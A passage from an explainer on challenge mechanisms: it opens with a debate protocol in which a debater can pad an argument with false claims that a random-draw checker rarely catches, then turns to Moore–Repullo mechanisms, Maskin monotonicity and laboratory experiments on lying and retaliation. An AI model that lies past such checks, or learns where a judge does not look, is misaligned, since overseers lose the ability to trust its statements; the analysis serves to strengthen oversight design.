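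Other strategies can do just as well, however. (The examples from here on are worked out from the published rules and are not in the paper.) Suppose all 99 papers support the claim, but Alice marks 33 of them as not supporting it. Her list of 66 passes the sensitivity test. Bob's lottery never selects the other 33 papers, so he draws only true marks and Alice wins every run. She incurs no penalty for her 33 lies, and anyone who collected her statements as training data would collect the lies too.

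A small change to the lottery would give Alice a reason to tell the truth. Suppose Bob reserved 5% of his draws for papers with zero weight. An honest Alice would still win every time, because all her marks are true. The Alice who lied about 33 papers would lose 5% of single runs, and if she had to survive 17 runs, she would lose about 58% of the time. The change would also lower Bob's chance of catching a wrong majority in a single run from 25.8% to 24.5%.

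A larger problem arises if Alice has no sufficiently sturdy honest argument. Suppose 60 papers support the claim, the limit is 4, and the judge can check a paper directly. The claim is true, and a majority of 60 to 39 doesn't look especially fragile. But the honest list has a sensitivity of 60/11, about 5.5, so Alice loses immediately if she submits it. If she falsely adds six papers, her list of 66 passes. Bob then draws one of the six with probability 6/66, or 1 in 11. (If a paper needs further splitting before the judge can check it, his chance of exposing the lie may be lower still.)

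The 1/4 guarantee requires 17 runs to catch a false majority with 99% probability. The padded list survives all 17 about 20% of the time, while the honest list never does. Lying is therefore Alice's better strategy, even though she is defending the right answer. The theorem assumes a sufficiently sturdy decomposition, and this one is too sensitive, so the case doesn't contradict it. If Alice could support the claim in a sturdier way, honesty would again be her better strategy, but the dominance result covers only questions for which she can.

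With a limit of 4, this affects every true majority of 50 to 65 papers. Raising the limit to 6 would let the honest list of 60 pass and would take 26 runs instead of 17, but majorities of 50 to 58 would still fail. A developer also shouldn't treat Alice's defeat as evidence that her answer was wrong, because she may have lost only because she lacked a sturdy argument.

The claim also needs qualifying for Bob, because his lottery isn't a dominant strategy, meaning one that does at least as well as any other against every opponent. If Alice always lies about the same 17 papers, a Bob who knows this can pick one of them and win in a single run, while the lottery catches her only 26% of the time. The lottery gives Bob the best guarantee against an Alice whose lies he can't locate. If he used any other fixed odds on the 66 papers, she could lie about some set of 17 with a smaller chance of getting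 caught.

Repetition makes the lottery approximately dominant when Alice's answer is wrong. After 17 runs, it catches her more than 99% of the time, so knowing where the lies are would add less than one percentage point. The shortfall is much larger when her answer is right but her list is padded. Against the list with six false papers, the lottery wins about 80% of the time, whereas a Bob who could recognise one of the six would always win.

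A Bob trained to win might therefore abandon the lottery and pick whichever paper looks suspicious. That would help if his suspicions were accurate, but if they followed a pattern Alice could learn, she could put her lies where he doesn't look. The developer could prevent this by having a computer calculate the weights and make the draw. Bob would then have no decisions to make, and the debate would become a weighted random check of Alice's argument.

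## The Moore–Repullo mechanism and why small doubts break it

Most of the protocols so far expose lies by having someone test at least one claim. Economists have designed mechanisms in which nobody tests anything if all goes well, because the threat of a challenge is enough to keep people truthful. John Moore and Rafael Repullo showed in 1988 how widely this works when everyone knows the relevant facts and knows that the others do too. Later work replaced this shared certainty with private signals that are almost always right. The truthful equilibrium can then disappear, and new equilibria can appear in which people lie and nobody challenges them.

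The main application is to contracts. A buyer and a seller may both see how good a product is without being able to prove it in court, so a contract that sets the price equal to the product's true value can't be enforced. A mechanism replaces that contract with rules a court can enforce about what the parties say and do. It fully implements the pricing rule if every equilibrium leads to the right price, whatever the product is worth.

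### A buyer, a seller and a fine

Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, explain the mechanism with an example from the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore. A seller has one item, which costs her nothing to make. It is worth either 14 or 10 to the buyer, and both of them know which. The aim is that the item always changes hands and the buyer pays exactly what it is worth to him. The rules are:

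1. The buyer says "high" or "low". If he says "high", he pays 14 and the game ends.
2. If he says "low", the seller can accept this, in which case he pays 10 and the game ends. Otherwise she challenges him.
3. After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine of 9 to a third party and can then buy the item for 6. If he buys it, the seller receives his 6 and also the fine. If he refuses, the seller pays the third party 9 as well, and a fair lottery decides which of the two gets the item.

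The table gives the buyer's payoff first and the seller's second:

| What happens | Item worth 14 | Item worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| "High" | 0, 14 | −4, 14 |
| "Low", no challenge | 4, 10 | 0, 10 |
| "Low", challenge, buyer buys at 6 | −1, 15 | −5, 15 |
| "Low", challenge, buyer refuses | −2, −2 | −4, −4 |

(In the last row, Aghion and colleagues count the item as worth the same to the seller as to the buyer. If it were worth nothing to her, she would get −9 there, and the argument would still work.)

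Subgame perfection lets us solve the game backward from the last move. Suppose the item is worth 14. After a challenge, the buyer gets −1 by buying and −2 by refusing, so he buys. The seller therefore gets 15 by challenging a "low" and 10 by accepting it, so she challenges. The buyer expects this, so he tells the truth, because he gets 0 for saying "high" and −1 for saying "low".

If the item is worth 10, the buyer would refuse the offer, because refusing leaves him with −4 and accepting leaves him with −5. A challenge would therefore leave the seller with −4 instead of 10, so she accepts a report of "low". The buyer gets 0 by saying "low" and −4 by saying "high", so again he tells the truth. In both cases the truthful outcome is the only subgame-perfect one.

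The offer at 6 tests the item's value. Once the buyer has paid the fine, he compares the item's value minus 6 with half its value, so he prefers to buy whenever the value is above 12. A buyer who lies about an item worth 14 ends up with 8 minus the fine, so he loses money only if the fine is larger than 8. In equilibrium, nobody pays a fine or makes the offer, so truthfulness depends entirely on what the buyer would do at a point that play never reaches.

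A Nash equilibrium puts no restriction on that point. Suppose the item is worth 14, the buyer says "low", the seller never challenges, and the buyer plans to refuse the offer if she does. He gets 4, his best possible payoff. She gets 10, and would get −2 by challenging. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium with the wrong price. Subgame perfection excludes it because, if challenged, the buyer would do better to take the offer than to refuse it.

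### When the seller trusts the buyer

Now suppose neither of them knows the value for certain. Each receives a private signal, high or low, that is almost always right. The payoffs stay the same, and only the information changes. Aghion and colleagues first consider signals with these probabilities, where ε is a small number:

| True value | Both high | Buyer high, seller low | Buyer low, seller high | Both low |
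|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 − ε − ε² | ε | ε²/2 | ε²/2 |
| 10 | ε²/2 | ε²/2 | ε | 1 − ε − ε² |

If ε is 1%, the seller's signal is wrong about once in 100 and the buyer's once in 10,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume from here on that the two values are equally likely before anyone sees a signal.

If the buyer always reported his signal truthfully in equilibrium, a seller with a high signal who heard "low" would conclude that the buyer's signal was low. Because his signal is much more reliable than hers, she would believe the item is worth 10 with a probability of about 99.5%. A challenge would probably fail and leave her with about −4, so she would accept the 10.

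A buyer with a high signal can work this out. He says "low", nobody challenges him, and he pays 10 for an item that is almost certainly worth 14. Because he gains by lying, no pure-strategy equilibrium has him always telling the truth.

When both knew the value, a seller who heard "low" about an item worth 14 learned only that the buyer was lying. Once she has any doubt about the value, his announcement is also evidence about it, and the more honest she thinks he is, the stronger that evidence is. Reducing ε doesn't help, because the buyer's signal becomes even more reliable compared with hers.

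Aghion and colleagues also rule out mixed strategies that come arbitrarily close to truthful play. Suppose the buyer almost always reports his signal truthfully, and the seller almost always challenges a "low" when her own signal is high and accepts it when her signal is low. Telling the truth then gets the buyer about 0 with either signal, while lying gets him at most about −1 with a high signal and about −4 with a low one. He strictly prefers telling the truth, so he always does. But if the buyer is always truthful, the seller never challenges a "low", which contradicts the assumption that she almost always does when her own signal is high.

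This result is narrower than it may sound, because "close to truthful play" covers the seller's challenges as well as the buyer's announcements. The mechanism still has an equilibrium in which the price is nearly always right. The following numbers come from solving the example and are not in the paper. When ε is 1%, a buyer with a high signal lies about 2.8% of the time, and a seller with a high signal challenges a "low" announcement about four times in five. At these rates, the buyer is indifferent between lying and telling the truth, and the seller between challenging and accepting.

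In this equilibrium, the buyer pays 14 for about 97% of the items worth 14, and items worth 10 sell at the right price more than 99% of the time. The rate of lying shrinks in proportion to ε. The buyer has to lie occasionally so that the seller has a reason to challenge, as in the inspection game. A contract designer could probably accept this equilibrium, but has no guarantee that the parties will play it.

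### An equilibrium where everyone says "low"

Aghion and colleagues construct a much worse equilibrium with different signals:

| True value | Both high | Buyer high, seller low | Buyer low, seller high | Both low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 − ε² | ε²/3 | ε²/3 | ε²/3 |
| 10 | ε² | ε/2 | ε/2 | 1 − ε − ε² |

When the signals differ, the low one is now probably right, whoever received it. The buyer's strategy is to say "low" whatever his signal, and to refuse the offer at 6 if the seller challenges him. The seller never challenges, whatever her signal.

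Before the game starts, a buyer with a high signal thinks there is only about a 0.5% chance that the item is worth 10. If the seller unexpectedly challenges him, in this equilibrium he takes the challenge as a mistake by a seller whose signal was low. He therefore concludes that their signals disagreed, and now puts the probability that the item is worth 10 at about 99.3%. (Aghion and colleagues round this to certainty.) Buying would then give him about −5 and refusing about −4, so he refuses.

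The seller expects the buyer to refuse, so a challenge would give her about −2 if her signal is high and −4 if it is low, and she accepts the 10 instead. The buyer knows she won't challenge, so when his signal is high he says "low" and expects a profit of about 4. When his signal is low, saying "low" is also better for him than paying 14. Every item therefore sells for 10, including those worth 14, however small ε becomes.

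Sequential equilibrium allows the buyer to believe that a challenge came from a seller with a low signal, because small mistakes could produce that belief. Suppose sellers with low signals challenge by mistake with probability η, and sellers with high signals do so with probability η². As η approaches zero, almost every mistaken challenge comes from a seller with a low signal.

With complete certainty, no pattern of mistakes could have had this effect. A buyer who knew that the item was worth 14 also knew that the seller knew it, so he could learn nothing about the value from a challenge, and his threat to refuse was empty. With a little doubt, refusing becomes his best move given what he has come to believe.

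Sequential equilibrium allows this belief, but it is rather strained. The buyer refuses only if a challenge makes 10 more likely than 14. This requires sellers with low signals to challenge by mistake roughly 2/ε times as often as sellers with high signals, which is 200 times as often if ε is 1% and two million times as often if ε is one in a million. (This ratio is also calculated from the example.) The payoffs give no reason for such a gap. A mistaken challenge costs a seller with a low signal 14 and one with a high signal 12, so if costlier mistakes are rarer, sellers with low signals should make them slightly less often.

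Aghion and colleagues find that forward induction, a stricter equilibrium concept, does not exclude the belief. Under forward induction, players avoid explaining a surprising move as one that could only have hurt whoever made it if another explanation is available. But a seller with either signal would gain from a challenge if the buyer responded by taking the offer, so the buyer still has no reason to rule out a low signal.

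The collapse of truthful reporting is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on unusual explanations of mistakes. A seller who trusts a truthful buyer is just applying Bayes' rule to an announcement she expected.

### What Maskin monotonicity requires

The pricing rule is vulnerable because it violates a condition named after the economist Eric Maskin. Suppose a rule selects outcome a in state θ′. The rule is Maskin monotonic if it also selects a in state θ″ whenever, for every player i and every alternative b,

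uᵢ(a, θ′) ≥ uᵢ(b, θ′) implies uᵢ(a, θ″) ≥ uᵢ(b, θ″).

In words, if a does not fall in anyone's ranking when the facts change, the rule has to keep choosing it.

In the example, the rule selects a, "the buyer gets the item and pays 10", when the item is worth 10. If the value rises to 14, the seller's ranking stays the same because she cares only about money. In the buyer's ranking, a doesn't fall relative to any alternative, because no alternative gives him more than the whole item. A monotonic rule would therefore still charge 10, but the intended rule charges 14.

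The violation occurs in only one direction. If the value falls from 14 to 10, paying 14 for the item becomes worse for the buyer than not trading at all, so a monotonic rule can change the price. The dangerous lie is therefore to describe a valuable item as a cheap one, as the buyer does in the bad equilibrium.

Maskin proved that any rule that can be fully implemented in Nash equilibrium must be monotonic. Suppose a mechanism has a Nash equilibrium that sets a price of 10 when the item is worth 10, so no player can reach an outcome they prefer by deviating alone. When the value rises to 14, the original deal does not fall in anyone's ranking, so still no player can gain by deviating alone. The same strategies therefore remain a Nash equilibrium, in which the item sells for 10 when it should sell for 14.

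Moore and Repullo got around this limit by requiring subgame perfection. The bad Nash equilibrium still exists in their mechanism, but it is not subgame perfect because the buyer plans to refuse the offer. All the extra power comes from a prediction about an off-path move, and a small doubt can overturn that prediction.

### From the example to all such mechanisms

The 2012 paper combined two earlier lines of work. *Subgame Perfect Implementation with Almost Perfect Information and the Hold-Up Problem* (Aghion, Fudenberg and Holden, 2009) showed that truthful reporting can fail. *Implementation with Near-Complete Information: The Case of Subgame Perfection* (Kunimoto and Tercieux, 2009) showed that small doubts can add bad equilibria to a much wider class of mechanisms.

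Two of the joint paper's theorems concern a general version of the buyer-seller mechanism. It has two players, finitely many possible preferences for each, and payments in money that each player values one for one. Player 1 states their own preferences, and player 2 can agree or challenge by naming different ones. After a challenge, player 1 pays a fine and chooses between two options. Someone with the stated preferences would choose one option, and someone with the preferences player 2 named would choose the other. If the choice supports the challenge, player 2 receives a reward equal to the fine. Otherwise, player 2 also pays a fine. The players then swap roles.

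A rule is strategy-proof if nobody could ever gain by misreporting their own preferences when asked for them directly. The pricing rule is not strategy-proof, because a buyer whose word settled the price would always say "low". Theorem 1 states that if, when everyone is certain of the facts, the general mechanism implements a rule that is not strategy-proof, then there are arbitrarily small information perturbations under which no pure-strategy equilibrium has both players stating their own preferences truthfully.

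Theorem 2 drops the condition on the rule. For any rule that the mechanism implements under certainty, there are arbitrarily small perturbations under which no sequential equilibrium is close to both players being truthful at every stage. This is because a player who trusts the other's statement repeats it instead of reporting their own conflicting signal. Such a player is not truthful by this definition, but the outcome need not be wrong. For example, if the rule is strategy-proof, the first player may have nothing to gain from the other's trust.

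Theorem 3 covers a far larger class of mechanisms. They can have any finite number of players, stages, messages and possible states, and players may move simultaneously as long as everyone sees all earlier moves. If such a mechanism implements in subgame-perfect equilibrium a rule that is not Maskin monotonic, there are arbitrarily small perturbations with a sequential equilibrium whose outcome stays wrong in at least one state. The result extends to countably infinite sets of messages if players still have best replies when they are nearly certain of the state.

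The proof generalises the "everyone says low" equilibrium. It labels the two states that violate monotonicity low and high, and starts from the equilibrium that gives the right outcome in the low state. By Maskin's argument, the same strategies form a Nash equilibrium in the high state, where their outcome is wrong. The remaining step is to make these strategies sequentially rational in the high state.

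A very small perturbation is enough for this. In the high state, everyone receives a high signal. In the low state, everyone usually receives a low signal, but with probability ε exactly one player receives a high signal by mistake. A player with a low signal therefore knows that the state is low, while a player with a high signal is nearly certain that it is high but can't rule out being the only one who received the wrong signal.

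If players with high signals follow the low-state strategies too, nobody can gain by deviating in either state. In the low state this holds because the strategies are an equilibrium, and in the high state because monotonicity fails.

If another player makes an unexpected move, a player with a high signal concludes that the others had low signals and that the state is low. Continuing with the low-state strategies is then optimal, because they were subgame-perfect in the low state. If only one player has deviated, that player learns nothing from their own move and plays a best reply from there. The proof supports these beliefs by having players with high signals make mistakes so rarely that any series of mistakes by players with low signals is a more likely explanation.

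Kunimoto and Tercieux work through the two-state case with explicit error rates, η for players with a low signal and η² for those with a high one. If ε is 1% and η is 1 in 10,000, then by their formula a challenge lowers the probability that a first player with a high signal assigns to the high state from about 99.5% to 2%. As η goes to zero, the probability after a challenge also goes to zero.

Their paper also explains why the bad equilibria can persist as ε goes to zero, despite a result of Kreps and Wilson that seems to rule this out. They proved that a limit of sequential equilibria of nearby games is a sequential equilibrium of the limiting game. But the proof assumes that every combination of state and signals has positive probability. Under complete certainty, every case in which someone's signal is wrong has zero probability, so the assumption fails.

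Under some common additional conditions, Maskin monotonicity is sufficient as well as necessary for Nash implementation. Theorem 3 therefore implies that, when those conditions hold and the mechanism must be robust to small doubts, a sequence of challenges can't implement any rule that a simpler one-shot mechanism couldn't. Maskin and Jean Tirole had relied on challenge mechanisms to argue that parties can write good contracts even about facts that no court can verify. Aghion and colleagues conclude that small doubts greatly weaken this argument, so older remedies, such as giving one party ownership of an asset, may still be useful.

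### The same problem without a sequence of moves

Subgame perfection is not the only refinement with this weakness. Chung and Ely (2003), in *Implementation with Near-Complete Information*, had already found a parallel result for undominated Nash equilibrium, which excludes any strategy that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. They use this example, in which one player chooses the row, the other chooses the column, and the letters are outcomes:

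| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | a | a |
| Bottom | b | c |

The row player always prefers c to a and a to b. The column player always likes a best, but prefers b to c in state 1 and c to b in state 2. The designer wants a in state 1 and c in state 2. This rule isn't monotonic, because it switches from a to c even though a hasn't fallen in either player's ranking.

In state 1, the only Nash equilibrium is Top and Left, which gives a. In state 2, Top and Left is still an equilibrium, but so is Bottom and Right, which gives c. A column player who is certain of state 2 should never choose Left, because it makes no difference if the row player chooses Top and gives b instead of c if the row player chooses Bottom. Excluding dominated strategies therefore leaves only c, the correct outcome in state 2.

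This reasoning fails if the column player assigns even a tiny probability to state 1. The row player might choose Bottom in state 1 and Top in state 2. The column player's choice would then matter only in state 1, where Left is better. Left is therefore no longer dominated, so the combination of Top and Left survives and produces the wrong outcome in state 2.

Chung and Ely prove that this happens to every non-monotonic rule when players have strict preferences, and in some more general cases. Their theorem and Theorem 3 don't imply each other, because a sequential equilibrium can include a dominated strategy, and an undominated equilibrium can include an off-path move that would be irrational if play reached that point.

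### Where small doubts do less damage

Theorem 3 applies to designers who need every equilibrium to be good. It shows that some small perturbation, though not necessarily every one, creates a bad equilibrium. A good equilibrium may exist alongside the bad one. Aghion and colleagues explicitly leave open that mixed equilibria could have nearly right outcomes, as the equilibrium with occasional lies does.

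The kind of doubt also matters. In the "everyone says low" equilibrium, the buyer changes his mind about what the item is worth *to him* because of something the seller did. Eccles and Wegner (2016), in *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation*, argue that people usually know their own preferences better than anyone else does, so they study perturbations in which players are certain of their own preferences and slightly unsure of each other's. They prove that when two players take turns, any two-stage mechanism that works under certainty is robust to such doubts. Mechanisms with more stages are often not robust to them.

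In one example, a firm offers a worker a high or a low wage, and the worker accepts or declines. A worker with good outside options would decline the low wage, so the firm should offer that worker the high one. If the worker knows the value of those options and the firm is slightly unsure of it, the only sequential equilibrium is very close to the intended one.

If instead the firm knows and the worker is slightly unsure, there are two. One has nearly right outcomes, with some mixing by workers. In the other, the firm offers everyone the high wage, because a worker who unexpectedly received a low offer would take it as a sign of having good outside options and might decline it. (Chung and Ely likewise note that their perturbations make some players unsure of their own preferences. When players do know their own preferences, they find much less cause for concern.)

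The buyer-seller mechanism has three stages, so Eccles and Wegner's guarantee doesn't cover it. But if the buyer knew the item's value for certain, the payoffs imply that he would always buy an item worth 14 after a challenge, whatever he thought of the seller's signal. A seller with a high signal could then gain by challenging a buyer who always said "low", so always saying "low" would no longer be an equilibrium. Fully truthful reporting would still fail, because a seller who expected the truth would accept every "low". The equilibrium with occasional lies would remain.

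Monotonic rules avoid the problem. Aghion and colleagues prove that a designer with at least three players can implement a rule robustly under three conditions. The rule must satisfy a slightly stronger form of monotonicity, it must allow any outcome that all players but one consider best, and each player must have some outcome that is worse for them than the intended one. In their mechanism, anyone who deviates from the intended equilibrium is strictly worse off, so a small enough doubt can't make deviating worthwhile. Whenever a set of strategies leads to a wrong outcome, someone can strictly gain by deviating, and a small enough doubt can't remove that gain either. The mechanism therefore doesn't rely on empty threats to sustain the good equilibrium or rule out bad ones.

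A small change would bring the pricing rule into this class. The designer could have the trade fall through 1% of the time while the buyer still pays the full 10 or 14. If the item is worth 10, the buyer prefers a 99% chance of getting it for 10 to getting it for certain at 10.11, because the extra certainty is worth only 0.10 to him. If the item is worth 14, the extra certainty is worth 0.14, so he prefers to pay the additional 0.11. The deal at 10 therefore drops below the certain deal in his ranking when the value rises to 14, which means a monotonic rule can charge a different price.

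Under this approximation, the contract requires the parties, one time in a hundred, to walk away from a trade that could benefit both. They would want to renegotiate at that point, and if they expect to, the rule is no longer implementable.

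## Repairs and laboratory tests of challenge mechanisms

According to the fragility theorem, small doubts about the facts can make Moore–Repullo mechanisms fail. But in experiments where people played these mechanisms for money, many buyers lied even when there was no doubt about the facts. In some versions, sellers also left lies unchallenged because buyers punished them for challenging.

### Lying when everyone knows the facts

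In *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (2018), Aghion, Fehr and colleagues recruited 348 students in Melbourne, half as buyers and half as sellers. The item for sale was worth 70 or 20 to the buyer, and the price was supposed to be half its value. A buyer who said "high" paid 35 and one who said "low" paid 10, unless the seller challenged. After a challenge, the buyer paid a fine of 25 and could buy the item for 25 if he had said "low" or for 75 if he had said "high". If he bought it, the seller received both the price and the fine. If he refused, nobody got the item and the seller also paid 25.

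Each student played ten rounds in which both sides knew the value and ten in which each side had a slightly unreliable signal. Half the sessions started with the noisy rounds. In the table, the noise level is the chance that a signal is wrong:

| | No noise | 5% noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers with a high signal who said "low" | 30.8% | 45.9% | 52.2% |
| Sellers with a high signal who accepted a "low" | 6.6% | 14.8% | 11.4% |
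| Sellers with a low signal who challenged a "low" | 4.8% | 20.7% | 18.8% |

Without noise, the later stages worked almost exactly as the theory predicts. Sellers challenged more than 93% of lies, and buyers who had lied then took the offer more than 90% of the time. Only the announcements departed from the theory. Buyers lied somewhat less often with practice, but the lying rate was still about a quarter in the last four rounds.

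These lies cost the buyers money on average. When the item was worth 70, a buyer who told the truth earned 35 if the seller accepted it and lost 25 if she challenged him anyway. A buyer who lied earned 60 if she let the lie pass and 20 if she challenged it. Given how often sellers actually challenged, telling the truth earned about 33 on average and lying about 23.

Many buyers expected something different. In follow-up sessions with 90 people and no noise, Aghion and colleagues paid buyers for accurate predictions of what sellers would do:

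| | Buyers' average prediction | What sellers did |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge a truthful "high" | 30.4% | 9.1% |
| Challenge a lie | 58.7% | 85.0% |

At the predicted rates, telling the truth would earn about 17 and lying about 37. At the actual rates, telling the truth earned about 30 and lying about 26, so honesty paid slightly more. These averages follow from the payoffs and assume that buyers respond to challenges in the most profitable way. In 73% of the cases where buyers told the truth, their own predictions implied that lying would have paid more. Aghion and colleagues infer that much of the honesty came from a preference for honesty rather than from the mechanism. They caution that this calculation is sensitive to errors in measuring beliefs, because the accurate predictions are close to 0% and 100%.

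About a quarter of the buyers in the follow-up lied in every one of the last ten rounds. They never found out how sellers respond to a truthful "high", so nothing corrected their fear of a challenge.

To test whether this fear caused the lying, Aghion and colleagues ran sessions with 82 more people in which sellers could not challenge a report of "high". In the second half of these sessions, only 7.1% of buyers with a high signal lied when there was no noise. The change works here because only the buyer's preferences depend on the facts. When both sides have something to report, a designer may need the challenges that buyers feared.

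Eric Maskin also suggested to the researchers that people who write their own contract can discuss beforehand how they will play it, which might reassure a nervous buyer. The students had no such discussion.

### What a little doubt adds

In the noisy rounds, each side saw a ball drawn from a container of 20, in which one or two balls had the wrong colour. Truthful play fails here for a different reason than in the earlier example, where the seller trusted the buyer too much. Suppose everyone is truthful, and a buyer with a low signal says "low" and is challenged. He concludes that the seller's signal was high. The two signals are equally reliable, so the item is worth 45 on average, and he buys it for 25. A seller with a low signal can foresee this. She gets 50 by challenging and 10 by accepting, so she challenges a report she believes to be true.

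The data matched both parts of this prediction. False challenges rose from under 5% to about 20%. Buyers with a low signal who had said "low" and were then offered the item took it about 30% of the time, compared with 2.4% without noise.

The theory explains the increase in lying less well. Sellers with high signals still challenged 85% to 89% of "low" announcements, so lying remained unprofitable on average. Buyers' expectations changed more. The share who thought that a seller would always challenge a lie fell from 42.4% to 25.4%, and the share who thought that she would never challenge the truth fell from 48.1% to 36.1%. In the mixed equilibrium that Aghion and colleagues consider most plausible for selfish players, noise produces false challenges but no lies by buyers. Buyers lie in the model only if they are also somewhat willing to hurt a seller who challenges them.

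But doubt also had an effect that fear of being challenged for telling the truth can't explain. When sellers could not challenge a "high" report, 27.0% of buyers lied with 10% noise, compared with the 7.1% who lied without noise.

Another 82 people played with signals that were wrong only 1% of the time. They lied about as often as people facing 5% noise, although false challenges were about half as common (10.3% against 20.8%). This fits the theory, in which arbitrarily small doubts can matter. But people may have reacted to hearing that signals could be wrong, without weighing how often.

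### Fines that invite retaliation

Revenge was expensive in the Melbourne experiment. A liar who refused the offer after a challenge gave up 45 to make the seller lose 75, or 60 cents for each dollar of damage. Aghion and colleagues cite estimates from a related experiment that people will sacrifice between 17 and 46 cents to destroy a dollar of the seller's money after a justified challenge. Few liars refused the offer at 60 cents, which is above that range.

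Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, studied a version in which the buyer could take revenge at little cost. The buyer could announce any of a range of values up to 300, and each side risked a fine of 250. Suppose the item is worth 260. An honest buyer pays 190, and one who announces 240 pays 175. If the seller challenges this small lie, the buyer pays the fine and can then buy the item for 245, only 15 less than it is worth.

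| After the buyer says 240 | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| No challenge | 85 | 175 |
| Challenge, buyer buys | −235 | 495 |
| Challenge, buyer refuses | −250 | −250 |

Refusing costs the buyer 15 and the seller 745, so a buyer will refuse if he is willing to give up about two cents to make the seller lose a dollar. A seller who cares only about money should challenge if she thinks the buyer will accept the offer at least 57% of the time.

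Buyers didn't accept nearly that often. In their online appendix, Fehr and colleagues report that buyers retaliated against justified challenges with very high probability and regularly told small lies. Sellers challenged about 20% of those lies, so roughly four out of five went through. Everyone knew what the item was worth, which means that this failure came entirely from motives. (An earlier version of the paper had the title *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight*.)

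Larger fines don't solve the problem. They make a lie more costly if the seller challenges it, but they also increase the damage a vengeful buyer can do by refusing. Fehr and colleagues prove that whenever the price varies with the item's value, every mechanism in this family fails for some mix of vengeful and forgiving players.

Their redesign relies on the seller's anger. Both sides announce a value at the same time, and if the announcements differ, the seller immediately pays a fine and then decides whether to challenge. The fine gives her a grievance against a lying buyer, and because she has already paid it, a challenge puts less of her money at risk. With the prices and fines above, a seller who is certain the buyer will retaliate loses 425 by challenging under the old rules and 175 under the new ones. To challenge, she would have to be willing to spend $1.27 per dollar of damage to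 the buyer under the old rules and 52 cents under the new ones.

Fehr and colleagues report high rates of truth-telling and efficiency with the new mechanism. The redesign makes a good equilibrium easier to sustain, but in theory it doesn't always exclude bad ones. Since the seller pays whenever the announcements differ, she may prefer to repeat a lie that she expects from the buyer. Fehr and colleagues construct a case where the new mechanism has an equilibrium in which both sides announce 240 for an item worth 260, while the old mechanism has only truthful equilibria.

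### When players know what they want

Eccles and Wegner answer the fragility theorem by allowing players to have doubts only about other people's preferences. Two-stage mechanisms then still work because the second player can't learn anything about their own preferences from the first move. The second player therefore chooses as they would under certainty, and the first player can rely on this. As a result, the outcome is right whenever both players' signals are right.

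A three-stage mechanism can still fail, because the player who moves second may draw the wrong conclusion about another player. Eccles and Wegner give an example in which a worker knows their own type and a firm is almost sure of it. The intended rule gives low types a high wage and high types a low one. The worker can take the low wage or ask for more. If the worker asks for more, the firm can pay the high wage or let the worker choose between two outside options, both worse for any worker than the low wage. High types would pick the option that the firm prefers to paying the high wage, and low types would pick the one it likes less than doing so.

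Under certainty, the firm pays low types who ask and sends high types to the outside options, so only low types ask. A little doubt creates another equilibrium, in which nobody asks. If a worker did ask, the firm would take this as a sign of a high type, regardless of its own signal, and would offer the outside options. Low types therefore settle for the low wage, which is the wrong outcome for them.

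In a related example, Eccles and Wegner add two more off-path outcomes, which remove this equilibrium. In the only remaining equilibrium, high types occasionally pretend to be low types, but less and less often as the signals improve. The intended outcome then almost always occurs, though not every time the signals are right.

Restricting doubts in this way seems reasonable for a worker who knows what other jobs are available, or a buyer who knows what an item would be worth in his own business. Eccles and Wegner add that their reasoning still holds if people are slightly uncertain about their own preferences, as long as others are more uncertain. The restriction is less reasonable when the other side knows more about what determines those preferences. A firm may know better than an applicant how unpleasant a job is, and a seller may know about defects that the buyer hasn't discovered.

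The Melbourne experiment falls outside the restriction because both sides had equally noisy signals about the buyer's value. In a direct test of Eccles and Wegner's argument, the buyer would know the value and only the seller would have to guess.

### Reporting before hearing the other side

A seller who hears "low" before deciding whether to challenge may change her mind because of that announcement. *Getting Dynamic Implementation to Work* (Chen, Holden and colleagues, 2023) avoids this with two-stage mechanisms in which the parties report simultaneously. The second stage follows only if the reports conflict.

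The earlier item worth 14 or 10 can illustrate the idea. (The numbers are made up for this purpose, and the published mechanism is more general.) Buyer and seller each report a value. If they agree, the item sells for that amount. If they disagree, the buyer pays a fine of 15 and chooses between buying the item for 6 and tossing a coin to get it for nothing. He prefers to buy if it is worth 14 and to toss if it is worth 10, so his choice reveals the value. The mechanism then compares the seller's report with that choice. If they match, she receives 15, and if they don't, she pays 15. Assuming the item is worth nothing to her, her payoffs are:

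| Value and seller's report | Buyer says "high" | Buyer says "low" |
|---|---|---|
| Worth 14, seller says "high" | 14 | 21 |
| Worth 14, seller says "low" | −9 | 10 |
| Worth 10, seller says "high" | 14 | −15 |
| Worth 10, seller says "low" | 15 | 10 |

For either value, the seller does better by telling the truth, whatever the buyer says. The buyer can therefore expect her to report truthfully, and he avoids the fine by doing the same. Nobody has to decide whether to challenge, because a disagreement triggers the test automatically.

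Now suppose the buyer knows the value and the seller has a signal that is sometimes wrong. If the two values are equally likely and her signal is wrong less than 4% of the time, she still does best to report it, whatever the buyer's strategy. He can't persuade her to disregard a high signal by saying "low", because she reports before she hears him. However, an honest buyer pays a fine whenever her signal is wrong.

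The 2023 paper uses initial rationalizability as its solution concept. This assumes that the players start out believing that everyone is rational, that everyone believes this of everyone else, and so on, but it doesn't require them to keep believing this after a surprise. In the illustration, a buyer who knows the value makes the same choice in the test however he explains the disagreement, so his beliefs at that point don't matter.

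They matter again if he is unsure of the value himself. As in the original mechanism, both sides could then settle on always saying "low", because he might take an unexpected disagreement as evidence that the item is worth only 10. The fragility theorem covers mechanisms with simultaneous moves, so simultaneous reports can't protect a non-monotonic rule against every kind of small doubt. Retaliation is also still cheap: in the illustration, a buyer who has lied about an item worth 14 can toss the coin out of spite, which costs him 1 and the seller 36.

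In experiments by Chen, Holden and colleagues, a simultaneous-report mechanism did well at getting people to tell the truth, both when they knew the facts and when they had slight doubts. It also led to efficient investment when buyer and seller each had to invest before trading. These results were better than the original mechanism's, although the theory doesn't guarantee them for all doubts.

### Accepting a small chance of the wrong outcome

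The altered pricing rule from the previous section, under which the trade falls through one time in a hundred, is a form of virtual implementation. The designer accepts a small probability of a wrong outcome in return for incentives that don't depend on threats that are never carried out. Abreu and Matsushima (1992), in *Virtual Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies*, showed how much this approach can achieve with three or more players.

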